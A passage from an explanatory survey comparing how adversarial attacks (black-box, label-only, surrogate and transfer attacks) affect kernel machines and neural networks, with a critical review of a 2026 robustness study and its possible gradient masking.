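In the two-feature network, v = (1, 1) gives g = (−1, −1) and v = (1, −1) gives g = (15, −15), which average to (7, −8). With more features, each entry of g mixes the slope of its own feature with random contributions from all the others that cancel only on average.

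An attack with n vectors per step and T steps takes 2nT queries regardless of the number of features d, but its estimate of the gradient gets less accurate as d grows. For a smooth score, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/n). On MNIST this is 0.04 for one vector and 0.34 for 100. A short ℓ2 step based on 100 vectors, or 200 queries, therefore moves the score about a third as far as a step of the same length along the exact gradient, which would take 1,568 queries to measure. Fifty such 200-query steps take 10,000 queries for one image.

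The paper also reports on two other gradient-free methods, including ZOO's, and concludes that the choice of method is relatively unimportant. Yadav and colleagues used SPSA for the black-box check on their kernel machines.

A linear SVM takes far fewer queries to attack this way. On MNIST, an all-black image has a score of b, and an image with only pixel j white has a score of wⱼ + b. An attacker can therefore recover the whole weight vector, which gives the gradient at every input, with 785 queries. The gradient of a deep network or a kernel SVM varies with the input, so the attacker has to estimate it again for each image and usually for each step.

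### Using only the label

A service can hide its scores and return only a label. A small change to the input then usually doesn't change the output, so finite differences can't estimate the gradient. But an attacker who has one correctly classified input and another with a different label can search for the boundary between them. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance.

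The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), extends this idea to many dimensions. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and tries small random moves that bring this input closer to the original image, keeping a move only if the label is still wrong. The input therefore travels along the boundary. The attack adjusts its step size as it goes. On standard image tasks, it found changes about as small as those from gradient-based attacks.

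*ADBA* (2024) tries to use fewer queries. Determining which of two directions reaches the boundary sooner normally takes a binary search along each. ADBA instead tests both directions at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better. It uses the median distance to the boundary because only one of two random directions then changes the label half the time, the highest possible rate. On six deep image models, ADBA outperformed four earlier label-only attacks.

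A label-only attack is unaffected by a flat score, so it works equally well on the first three classifiers in the first section's table.

### Training a surrogate

Biggio and colleagues used surrogates to attack SVMs, as did Han and Rubinstein. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration of such an attack against a remotely hosted deep network. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) then extended the method to other types of target and surrogate.

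The attacker starts with 100 MNIST images, gets their labels from the target and trains a first surrogate. For each image, the attacker computes the surrogate's input gradient and changes every pixel by 0.1 according to the gradient's sign at that pixel. The target labels these new images, and the attacker trains a new surrogate on the enlarged set. The number of images doubles each round, from 100 to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Limiting each round after the third to 400 new images reduces the total for ten rounds from 102,400 queries to 3,600.

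Reversing the direction of the pixel changes every three rounds usually made the surrogates more accurate. The table shows how often the resulting surrogates gave the same label as the target on MNIST test images. A nearest-neighbour classifier returns the label of the most similar training image.

| Surrogate | Deep network as target | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
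|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 89.3% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 34.1% | 71.0% |

Linear SVMs did poorly as surrogates. They matched 79.8% of the labels from another SVM, but 12% of those from a deep network or logistic regression, barely better than guessing among ten digits. A linear SVM can represent the same boundaries as logistic regression, so the low match rates are probably due to the special rule that Papernot and colleagues used to choose queries for SVMs.

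They also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, without knowing what methods the services used. Both classifiers were about 92% accurate. Using 800 queries, a logistic-regression surrogate and FGSM with a budget of 0.3, they made Amazon's classifier mislabel 96.19% of images and Google's 88.94%. With 6,400 queries and a deep surrogate, the rate for Google rose to 97.17%. Once trained, a surrogate could be used to attack all 10,000 test images without further queries. A change of 0.3 is 76 grey levels, which is noticeable.

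Amazon's documentation later showed that its service used logistic regression, so the 96.19% applies to a linear model. Papernot and colleagues retrained the classifier on Google's service with adversarial examples in the training data, but examples from a new surrogate still fooled it 94.2% of the time.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

The surrogate attack depends on transfer, where an example that fools one model also fools another. Models trained for the same task often rely on the same features. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic-regression models trained to tell 3s from 7s on separate sets of images. Their weights are similar, so a change that lowers one model's score also lowers the other's.

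Szegedy and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples transfer between the MNIST models whose minimum distortions appeared earlier. Each row of the table shows the error rates of all six models on adversarial examples made for one of them.

| Attacked model | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Linear, decay 0.01 | Linear, decay 1 | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
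|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear, decay 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Linear, decay 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| Two layers of 100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| Two layers of 200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
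| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| None (clean images) | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |

Adversarial examples transferred poorly between many of the models. Examples from the smaller two-layer network raised the error of the first linear model from 6.7% to 28.9%, but had no effect on the linear model with the strongest weight decay. Examples made from that linear model transferred best, causing both two-layer networks to misclassify almost half the images. They were also the most distorted, but the size of the distortion alone can't explain their success, because random noise twice as large caused far fewer errors.

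The low rates result partly from searching for the smallest change. An example found this way barely crosses the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary may be slightly further away. In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Examples made for one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time. When they scaled up the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of 0.1 caused errors 2.7% of the time. An attacker who relies on transfer should therefore make the largest change allowed.

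### Transfer between different types of model

Papernot and colleagues made a wider comparison that included linear SVMs. They first trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred from one logistic regression model to another, compared with at least 49% between deep networks. SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resistant to this transfer, and the paper suggests that the SVM's wide margin helped.

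The comparison is biased towards the SVMs, however. The attack on them changed each image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, while FGSM with a budget of 0.3 can change an MNIST image by up to 8.4. The SVM attack also moved against the weight vector of the correct class and ignored those of the rival classes, so it didn't take the shortest route to a wrong label.

Papernot and colleagues tested transfer between different types of model. They matched the average sum of absolute pixel changes across the attacks, except for the attack on decision trees, which made much smaller changes. A linear SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The decision tree's error rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, depending on which type of model the examples were made for. An ensemble that took a vote among all five types misclassified up to 44.14%.

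The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Nearest neighbour was also fairly resistant, while the linear SVM was among the classifiers that were considerably more vulnerable. In this experiment, an attacker without the target's gradient would have found the SVM easier to fool than the deep network, contrary to the usual claim that deep networks are easier to attack. Adversarial examples made for logistic regression fooled the SVM at a high rate, which is not surprising because both are linear classifiers trained on the same pixels. The results don't cover kernel SVMs.

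### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer using the same first-order expansion as FGSM. Suppose an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε follows the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

The length of the target's input gradient determines how much damage a white-box attack could do. The cosine of the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is the share of this damage that a transferred attack does.

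For example, suppose the target is the two-feature network at (0.5, 0.4), and the surrogate's score depends only on the first feature. The target's gradient is (7, −8) and the surrogate's is (1, 0), so the cosine between them is 7/10.6 = 0.66. The attacker needs a change of 0.028 to reach the boundary by following the target's gradient, and 0.043 by following the surrogate's.

When inputs have many features, a surrogate model is useful even if its gradient is poorly aligned with the target's. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is about 39 times as effective as random noise, although the attacker needs a change ten times as large as in a white-box attack.

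The third factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss. Demontis and colleagues measure it as the variance of the loss at a given input when they retrain the surrogate on different samples of data. If the variance is high, the attack may be following bumps in the loss that exist only in that surrogate.

They tested the theory on MNIST by training models to tell 8s from 9s. The target and the surrogate each had their own 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each type of model, including linear SVMs, Gaussian SVMs and networks with two hidden layers. The experiments had three main results for SVMs and networks:

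- **Strong regularisation protected the target.** Within each type, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack.
- **Strongly regularised models were better surrogates on average.** Their losses varied less between training sets. They worked nearly as well with only 20% of the surrogate training data, about 1,180 images.
- **Nonlinear models tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones.** This again contradicts the idea that simpler classifiers are safer.

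Gradient size explains differences between two SVMs or between two networks, but Demontis and colleagues warn against using it to compare an SVM with a network, since different types of model produce scores on different scales. In their experiment, the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable.

Alignment also predicted how well black-box attacks worked compared with white-box ones. An attacker can't measure alignment without the target's gradient, but can make an attack more likely to succeed by choosing a strongly regularised surrogate. The main findings held for Android malware detectors, where the attack could add up to 30 features to an app.

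Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no useful gradient, but small changes often fooled them on MNIST. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed the answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, because an attack that adds only a few features is unlikely to affect every tree.

### From a deep network to an SVM

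*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacks transfer between models that use different features. The researchers attacked VGG16, a deep image network, and gave the altered CIFAR-10 images to SVMs. The SVMs' input was only a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a summary of the directions of edges in each small region of an image. These gradients are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, unrelated to a model's input gradient. The summary discards much of the detail in an image, so it might have removed the perturbation too.

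In tests by Hsain and colleagues, FGSM with a stated budget of 4/255 lowered the accuracy of a linear SVM from 42.0% to 27.4%, and PGD lowered it to 32.5%. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM lowered it to 17.7%. The accuracy of a Gaussian SVM fell much further, from 74.3% to 31.0% at 4/255, but that drop is misleading because the models were tested on the images used to train them. In cross-validation, the Gaussian SVM was only 33.4% accurate on new images, so most of its apparent accuracy came from memorising. The linear SVM had nearly the same accuracy in both tests, which makes its result more reliable.

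The stated budgets are also doubtful. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the original and attacked images at a budget of 8/255. Changes that small could lower the similarity that much only if the images were almost black. Hsain and colleagues either calculated the similarity on transformed images or made larger changes than they stated.

FGSM transferred better than PGD in every test. On AlexNet, another deep network, FGSM cut accuracy from 90% to 77%, while PGD cut it to 83%. On VGG16 itself, PGD was much stronger, leaving about 1% accuracy compared with 18% under FGSM. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details specific to VGG16. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that an attack transfers poorly if it depends on the peculiarities of its surrogate model.

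### The cost of hiding the gradient

The table compares the attacks on an MNIST classifier.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| White-box gradient | the model's internals | none |
| Finite differences on a linear SVM | scores | 785 for all images |
| Finite differences on a network or kernel SVM | scores | 1,568 per gradient |
| SPSA | scores | 2 per random vector |
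| Boundary Attack or ADBA | labels | varies, with a new search for each image |
| Surrogate trained on the target's labels | labels and about 100 images | 800 to 6,400 for all images |
| Surrogate trained on the attacker's own data | similar labelled data | none |

Hiding the gradient does make attacks harder. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues note in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* that query attacks often need thousands of queries per example, which a service can slow down or block. They also argue that published transfer rates are probably too optimistic, because the surrogate and target usually share a benchmark's data and labels. A real attacker may not even know the full list of labels the target uses.

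An attacker can get around a limit on queries by training a surrogate on separate data, and can get around hidden scores with a search that uses only the predicted labels. Neither measure moves the decision boundary of an SVM or a network. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, 2017) suggests that defences against transfer may be possible even for models that remain vulnerable to direct attack. Such a model would still have adversarial examples close to its inputs, and anyone with a copy of the model could find them by following its gradient.

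## Measured robustness of kernel machines and neural networks

Few researchers have attacked kernel machines and neural networks under the same conditions, and their results disagree. A 2014 test found a model built from Gaussian-shaped units harder to fool than a linear classifier or a deep network. A 2021 thesis found that kernel classifiers and networks fail in similar ways. A much larger 2026 study found kernel machines more robust on simple images, often by a wide margin.

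### Early comparisons

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used FGSM to attack three types of model on MNIST, changing each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range. People can still read the altered digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper.

| Model | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
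| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network gives a class a high probability only near a stored centre, and that probability falls with distance in every direction. Its average confidence on unaltered digits was 60.6%, so a user could avoid many of its mistakes by ignoring answers with very low confidence. The paper calls such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples in this limited sense.

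The same difference appeared on inputs of random noise, where a classifier should give no digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network failed on 98.35% of these inputs and the linear softmax on 59.8%, while the RBF network never failed. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, whereas a Gaussian score falls toward zero.

The 55.4% is weak evidence about SVMs, though. It comes from a single gradient step, and the paper doesn't give the RBF network's error rate on clean digits, so the network might have made some of the errors without the attack. An attacker who aimed for confident mistakes might also have found some. The researchers tried to build deeper RBF networks, but every model with enough RBF behaviour to resist attack had a high error rate on its own training data.

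Han and Rubinstein's results show how much the choice of attack can change such a ranking. Their quotient attack removed the apparent advantage of Gaussian SVMs with γ = 0.5 over linear ones on MNIST. It changed the pixels by an average total of 17.4 to 18.1 for the Gaussian SVMs and 19.3 to 20.9 for the linear ones, so the Gaussian SVMs needed a slightly smaller change. The attack doesn't look for the shortest change, so these totals are only a rough guide to distance.

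In *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, a master's thesis at MIT, Wang (2021) concluded from experiments that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues, who ran the 2026 study, consider the thesis the closest earlier work. They report that Wang tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels and found neither robust. They reached the opposite conclusion for Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, provided the models are properly tuned.

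### The 2026 comparison

Yadav and colleagues trained three kinds of kernel machine, which differ in the loss they minimise. SVMs use the hinge loss, kernel logistic regression uses the logistic loss (or cross-entropy when there are more than two classes), and kernel ridge regression uses the squared difference between the scores and target values. Each used a Gaussian kernel or a Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ). The length scale σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For a Gaussian kernel, γ = 1/(2σ²).

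The networks were fully connected networks with two to five layers; LeNet-5, a small convolutional network designed for reading digits; and WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network. Yadav and colleagues also included adversarially trained fully connected networks and LeNets.

Most of the tests used three sets of 28 × 28 greyscale images: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits like those in MNIST). Smaller tests used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and three tabular datasets.

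They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation images. For kernel ridge regression they searched over the length scale and the strength of the penalty on large weights, and for the fully connected networks they searched over width, depth, learning rate and weight decay.

They then attacked every model with PGD (100 steps of size ε/10) and APGD, both using the cross-entropy loss, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. They also ran the black-box attack SPSA to check for gradient masking.

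### Results on simple images

The table shows robust accuracy under PGD for some of the models with standard training. Budgets are in grey levels out of 255.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | 8 | 20 | 40 | KMNIST, clean | 8 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
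| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 4.5% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 3.2% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 13.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 30.6% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines were far more robust than the networks. Laplacian ridge regression was almost exactly as accurate as LeNet on clean images but kept more than twice as much of its accuracy at a budget of 8. WideResNet was the most accurate model on clean images but lost nearly all of its accuracy at that budget.

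On KMNIST, both networks beat every kernel machine in the table at a budget of 8. The three Laplacian models had overtaken both networks by a budget of 20, but the Gaussian SVM stayed behind LeNet at every budget shown. Results on QMNIST were similar at small budgets. At 8, WideResNet kept 98.3% and LeNet 96.4%, compared with 96.5% for Laplacian ridge regression and 95.7% for Gaussian logistic regression. Whether kernel machines are more robust therefore depends on the budget for two of the three main datasets. Yadav and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of kernel machines falls more gradually as the budget grows.

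The most striking result is for Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST. At a budget of 40, the models that Yadav and colleagues single out kept the following accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian logistic regression | 73.4% |
| Adversarially trained LeNet | 28.0% |
| Adversarially trained fully connected network | 20.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 16.2% |
| Gaussian ridge regression | 12.5% |

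The two networks were trained against a budget of only 16, and this test used two and a half times that. The figure for the SVM is also in doubt, because the Gaussian SVM keeps 3.9% at the same budget in the comparison of PGD with SPSA. Either the two figures describe SVMs with different settings or one figure is wrong. By the lower figure, the Gaussian SVM is no more robust than a LeNet with standard training.

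Logistic regression's robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images. The Gaussian version correctly classified 87.0% of clean Fashion-MNIST images, 3.6 percentage points fewer than LeNet, and 72.3% at a budget of 8. Among the models compared on that dataset, only its adversarially trained counterpart was less accurate on clean images.

Yadav and colleagues also trained separate models to distinguish each of the 45 pairs of classes. The kernel machines were more robust on most pairs, sometimes by a large margin. For T-shirts and bags at a budget of 20, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than a fully connected network.

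A minority of images could account for a difference in average accuracy, so the researchers also estimated the smallest change that fooled each model on individual images. They used only images that every model had classified correctly, which removed the effect of clean accuracy. On the median KMNIST image, fooling logistic regression took a change nearly twice as large as fooling either adversarially trained network. However, these distances depend on the same attacks as the accuracies, so an attack that fails on a kernel machine would inflate both its measured accuracy and its distances.

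The results for ℓ2 attacks were less dramatic. Laplacian ridge regression with standard training was about as robust as networks trained to resist changes of length 1.

### Kernel smoothness and length scale

The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels belong to the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν controls smoothness. The Laplacian kernel has ν = ½ and a sharp peak at each training point. As ν grows, the kernel becomes smoother and approaches the Gaussian. When Yadav and colleagues varied only ν, smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, robustness varied little and showed no clear pattern.

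ν also controls how quickly similarity fades at long range. At a distance of ten length scales, the Laplacian kernel is 0.00005 and the Gaussian is about 2 × 10⁻²². A Laplacian machine's score is therefore less likely to become too flat for an attack to follow.

Shorter length scales generally made Laplacian ridge regression more robust, though often less accurate on clean images. With a Gaussian kernel, the effect varied between datasets. A stronger penalty on large weights could improve robustness at large budgets on the three main datasets, though it also lowered accuracy somewhat. It gave no consistent benefit on SVHN.

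These results seem to conflict with the guarantee derived earlier for Gaussian kernels. With length scale σ, no change shorter than |f(x)|σ/‖f‖ can flip the label, so halving σ halves the guaranteed distance if the score f(x) and the norm ‖f‖ stay the same. A one-dimensional example shows how measured robustness can rise while the guaranteed distance falls. Suppose a kernel machine has a training point of class +1 at 0 with coefficient 1, and one of class −1 at 3 with coefficient 5. An attacker starts from x = −0.1.

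| Length scale σ | Guaranteed distance | True distance to the boundary | First gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.06 | towards the boundary |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.47 | away from it |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.57 | away from it |

The guaranteed distance is calculated as if the score fell at the steepest possible rate all the way to the boundary. A shorter length scale permits steeper slopes, so the guaranteed distance shrinks even if the boundary is no closer.

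The boundary moves away from the input as σ shrinks. It lies at 1.5 − 0.54σ², where the two kernel terms are equal. When σ is small, the nearer training point outweighs the other almost regardless of their coefficients, so the boundary approaches the midpoint between them. The kernel machine becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be very robust when the classes are far apart.

But the attack also stops working. At σ = 0.5, the point at 3 has almost no influence on the gradient at x = −0.1. The attack therefore lowers the score by moving left, away from the point at 0, and never reaches the boundary. A study that relied on this attack would report a large gain in robustness, although the true distance rose by only 39%. Starting the attack from random points can help, since any start to the right of 0 leads to the boundary.

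The Laplacian kernel has an even weaker guarantee. If |f(x)|/‖f‖ is 0.1 and σ is 1, then by the feature-space argument, input changes up to 0.1 can't alter a Gaussian SVM's classification, but for a Laplacian SVM the limit is only 0.005. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak, so even a tiny change to an input moves it a long way in the feature space. Yet the Laplacian SVM was more robust than the Gaussian one in most of the measurements. The guarantees are too loose to determine whether a rougher kernel is more robust.

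### Recursive feature machines

An ordinary Gaussian or Laplacian kernel treats every pixel as equally important. A recursive feature machine learns which directions in the input matter, and it does so with the input gradient:

1. Train kernel ridge regression with the ordinary distance between inputs.
2. Compute the input gradient at every training point, multiply each gradient by its own transpose, and average the results to get a matrix M.
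3. Multiply every input by the square root of M, which stretches the directions the scores are most sensitive to, and train again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Yadav and colleagues allowed up to five rounds.

This usually improved accuracy on clean images. On Fashion-MNIST, the machines kept most of the robustness of ordinary kernel ridge regression, but they were clearly less robust on KMNIST and QMNIST. With a Laplacian kernel, each further round tended to reduce robustness.

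The stretching is a likely cause. If M multiplies changes along one direction by 2, an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 in that direction gets the effect of moving it by 0.2. A gradient attack would also choose the stretched directions.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, learning features made a Gaussian kernel machine more accurate on clean images but less accurate under larger attacks. Clean accuracy rose from 62.6% with the fixed kernel to 82.5% with the recursive machine, which learns features. The recursive machine was still ahead at an attack budget of 2, with 56.6% against 53.9%, but it was behind at 4, with 36.1% against 46.0%, and at 20, with 9.8% against 21.3%. Yadav and colleagues still found that a Gaussian recursive machine was the best overall of the models they tested on SVHN.

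### Random features and a false result

Random features approximate the kernel with a fixed number of randomly chosen waves, so the classifier does not have to compare each input with every training point. It evaluates each wave at the input and takes a weighted sum of the results. Yadav and colleagues used between 10,000 and 60,000 waves in the tests with ten classes.

With a Gaussian kernel, adding more waves steadily improved robustness. This contradicts Hassani and Javanmard's theoretical prediction that excess random features make a model less robust. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumptions about the features are unrealistic.

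With a Laplacian kernel, the results were badly misleading. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 50,000 waves on KMNIST.

| Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 2/255 | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

This model has almost no robustness at that budget, although it would rank almost level with the study's best result, 73.4% for Gaussian logistic regression, if judged by PGD alone.

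Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the frequencies of the waves. Approximating a Laplacian kernel requires drawing these frequencies from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does. In one dimension, about 1 draw in 1,600 is more than 1,000 times the typical size, so 50,000 draws would include about 30 of them. A ripple with a hundredth of the main trend's height but a thousand times its frequency has a slope ten times as steep. The gradient then mostly follows the ripples, which reverse direction before the attack has moved far. SPSA compares scores at two separated points, so the ripples affect it much less.

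A Laplacian kernel machine that computes the kernel exactly has no such ripples. For the exact kernel machines, PGD always did at least as well as SPSA, and Yadav and colleagues concluded that the machines' gradients were not masked.

### Colour photographs and tabular data

The advantage of kernel machines was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes versus frogs. On four of the five pairs, kernel machines beat fully connected networks, by at most four points. LeNets were about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. These results don't support the paper's statement that kernel machines were consistently more robust than both types of network on CIFAR-10.

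The experiments on tabular data used an attack called CaFA, which changes a record and then tries to repair any values that break the dataset's rules, such as combinations that can't occur together. The table shows accuracy after the repair step.

| Dataset and budget | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites, 0.01 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
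| Phishing websites, 0.075 | 31.5% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bank marketing, 0.01 | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Bank marketing, 0.075 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| Adult (income prediction), 0.01 | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| Adult (income prediction), 0.075 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.4% |

No model family is the most robust in every comparison. Small differences in the table mean little, because the percentages count only the altered records that satisfy the rules, and those records may differ between models. On the bank data, the network's accuracy even rose from 87.8% to 90.3% after the first stage of an attack.

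### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed and tuned these attacks for neural networks, and that the attacks may therefore overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because a kernel machine's loss should be smooth. But smoothness doesn't prevent the failure that Han and Rubinstein found, where the gradients of Gaussian SVMs led away from the boundary even though the scores were smooth.

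Han and Rubinstein also argued that attacking the difference between two class scores would fail in the same way as attacking one score, because the difference can shrink without changing sign. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends only on this difference, so its gradient lies along the same line as the gradient of the difference. Yadav and colleagues cite the earlier paper as evidence that less smooth kernels are more robust, but they don't report trying the quotient attack that overturned its ten-class results on MNIST.

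Attacks that use cross-entropy have another weakness against kernel ridge regression with ten classes. The gradient of the loss raises each wrong class's score in proportion to its softmax probability. Ridge regression usually trains its scores towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the scores stay close together and softmax makes the probabilities nearly equal. Suppose the correct class and its closest rival both have a score of 0.5 and the other eight classes have 0. The attack gives the rival only 1.65 times as much weight as each of the other eight, which together get almost five times the rival's weight even though they are not close to overtaking the correct class. In a network where the closest rival's logit is 5 above those of the other wrong classes, the rival gets 148 times as much weight as any of them. An attack that is well aimed at a network can therefore be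 poorly aimed at a kernel machine.

The other three attacks in AutoAttack might have exposed such problems, but Yadav and colleagues used only APGD with cross-entropy. In one example from Croce and Hein, changing the attack's loss reduced a network's accuracy from 89.48% to 0%.

SPSA is only a partial check for gradient masking. It estimates the gradient of the same cross-entropy loss that PGD uses, so a misleading gradient would misdirect both attacks. It was also weak here because Yadav and colleagues averaged just 16 random directions per step, or 32 for logistic regression. With 784 pixels, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.14 or 0.20 with the true gradient of a smooth loss. At a budget of 32 on KMNIST, the Gaussian SVM kept 71.1% accuracy under SPSA but 13.7% under PGD. Such a weak attack can reveal severe masking, as it did with the Laplacian random features, but could easily miss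 a milder case. The published SPSA results for ten-class Gaussian logistic regression cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, but not KMNIST, where that model had its most impressive score.

The attacks also seem to have worked reasonably well. The accuracy of both SVMs falls close to zero at large budgets, which would be unlikely if the gradients were useless. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 8, a better attack would have to lower the accuracy of Laplacian ridge regression by another 39 points to erase its advantage over LeNet. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by more than 30 points for only eight of 49 published defences, so a complete reversal on Fashion-MNIST is possible but unlikely. The smaller advantages on KMNIST are much less certain.

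### Whether the models were comparable

Choosing every model by its clean accuracy treats the families equally, but it doesn't find the most robust model in each. Wang's thesis gives theoretical evidence that accuracy on clean data and robustness are more likely than not to conflict. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the more accurate of WideResNet and LeNet was far easier to fool. Accepting slightly lower accuracy might yield a much more robust network or kernel machine.

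Long training may also put the networks at a disadvantage. Yadav and colleagues trained their fully connected networks for 200 passes through the data in the ten-class tests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found, on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, that networks became more accurate but also more vulnerable when training continued past about 40 passes, so selecting networks by accuracy favours longer training.

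Unlike plain kernel machines, convolutional networks are also largely shift-invariant, which means that moving an object within the image changes their output very little. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves in a simple example that this property can make a classifier easier to attack, and shows experimentally that the same can happen in networks trained on real data. LeNet may therefore be less robust than a Gaussian kernel machine partly because of its shift invariance. The fully connected networks don't have this property, so they make a cleaner comparison, and they were also less robust than kernel machines on most of the image tasks.

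Depth could also matter, but its effect seems to depend on the task. elShehaby (2025) found in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that extra layers could make network intrusion detectors significantly less robust, often without improving their performance. The effect on image classifiers was more modest. The study compares neural networks only with one another, not with SVMs.

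The choice of datasets favours kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they used only simpler datasets, on which kernel machines are competitive. Deep networks are mostly used for harder tasks, on which plain kernels are much less accurate. The differences on CIFAR-10 were small and mixed, which is a reason to doubt that the results on clothing and handwriting extend to harder tasks.

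Differences in training loss can also confound the comparison. Hein and Andriushchenko avoided this in 2017 by training both their kernel machines and networks with cross-entropy, so any difference had to come from the type of function or the regularisation. In the 2026 study, kernel logistic regression is the only kernel machine that shares its loss with the networks. It was also the most robust kind of kernel machine at large budgets on Fashion-MNIST and, with a Gaussian kernel, on KMNIST.

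The gap within the kernel family is larger than most gaps between families. On KMNIST at a budget of 40, Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% and the Gaussian SVM at most 16.2%. Both compute a weighted sum of Gaussian similarities to training points, and they differ only in their length scale and in how training determines the weights. A kernel alone therefore doesn't make a classifier robust, and the strongest result in favour of kernel machines comes from logistic regression, not an SVM.

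## Whether the difference comes from the architecture or from training

Kernel machines resisted attacks better than neural networks in some cases, and either the architecture or the training could explain why. A network learns its own features and may learn fragile ones, while an ordinary kernel's features are fixed before training starts. The cause could instead be training, because the usual loss has no term for how sensitive the score is to the input. Researchers can test both explanations, for example by training the same network differently or by making a network so wide that it behaves as a kernel machine.

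### Features that predict well but break easily

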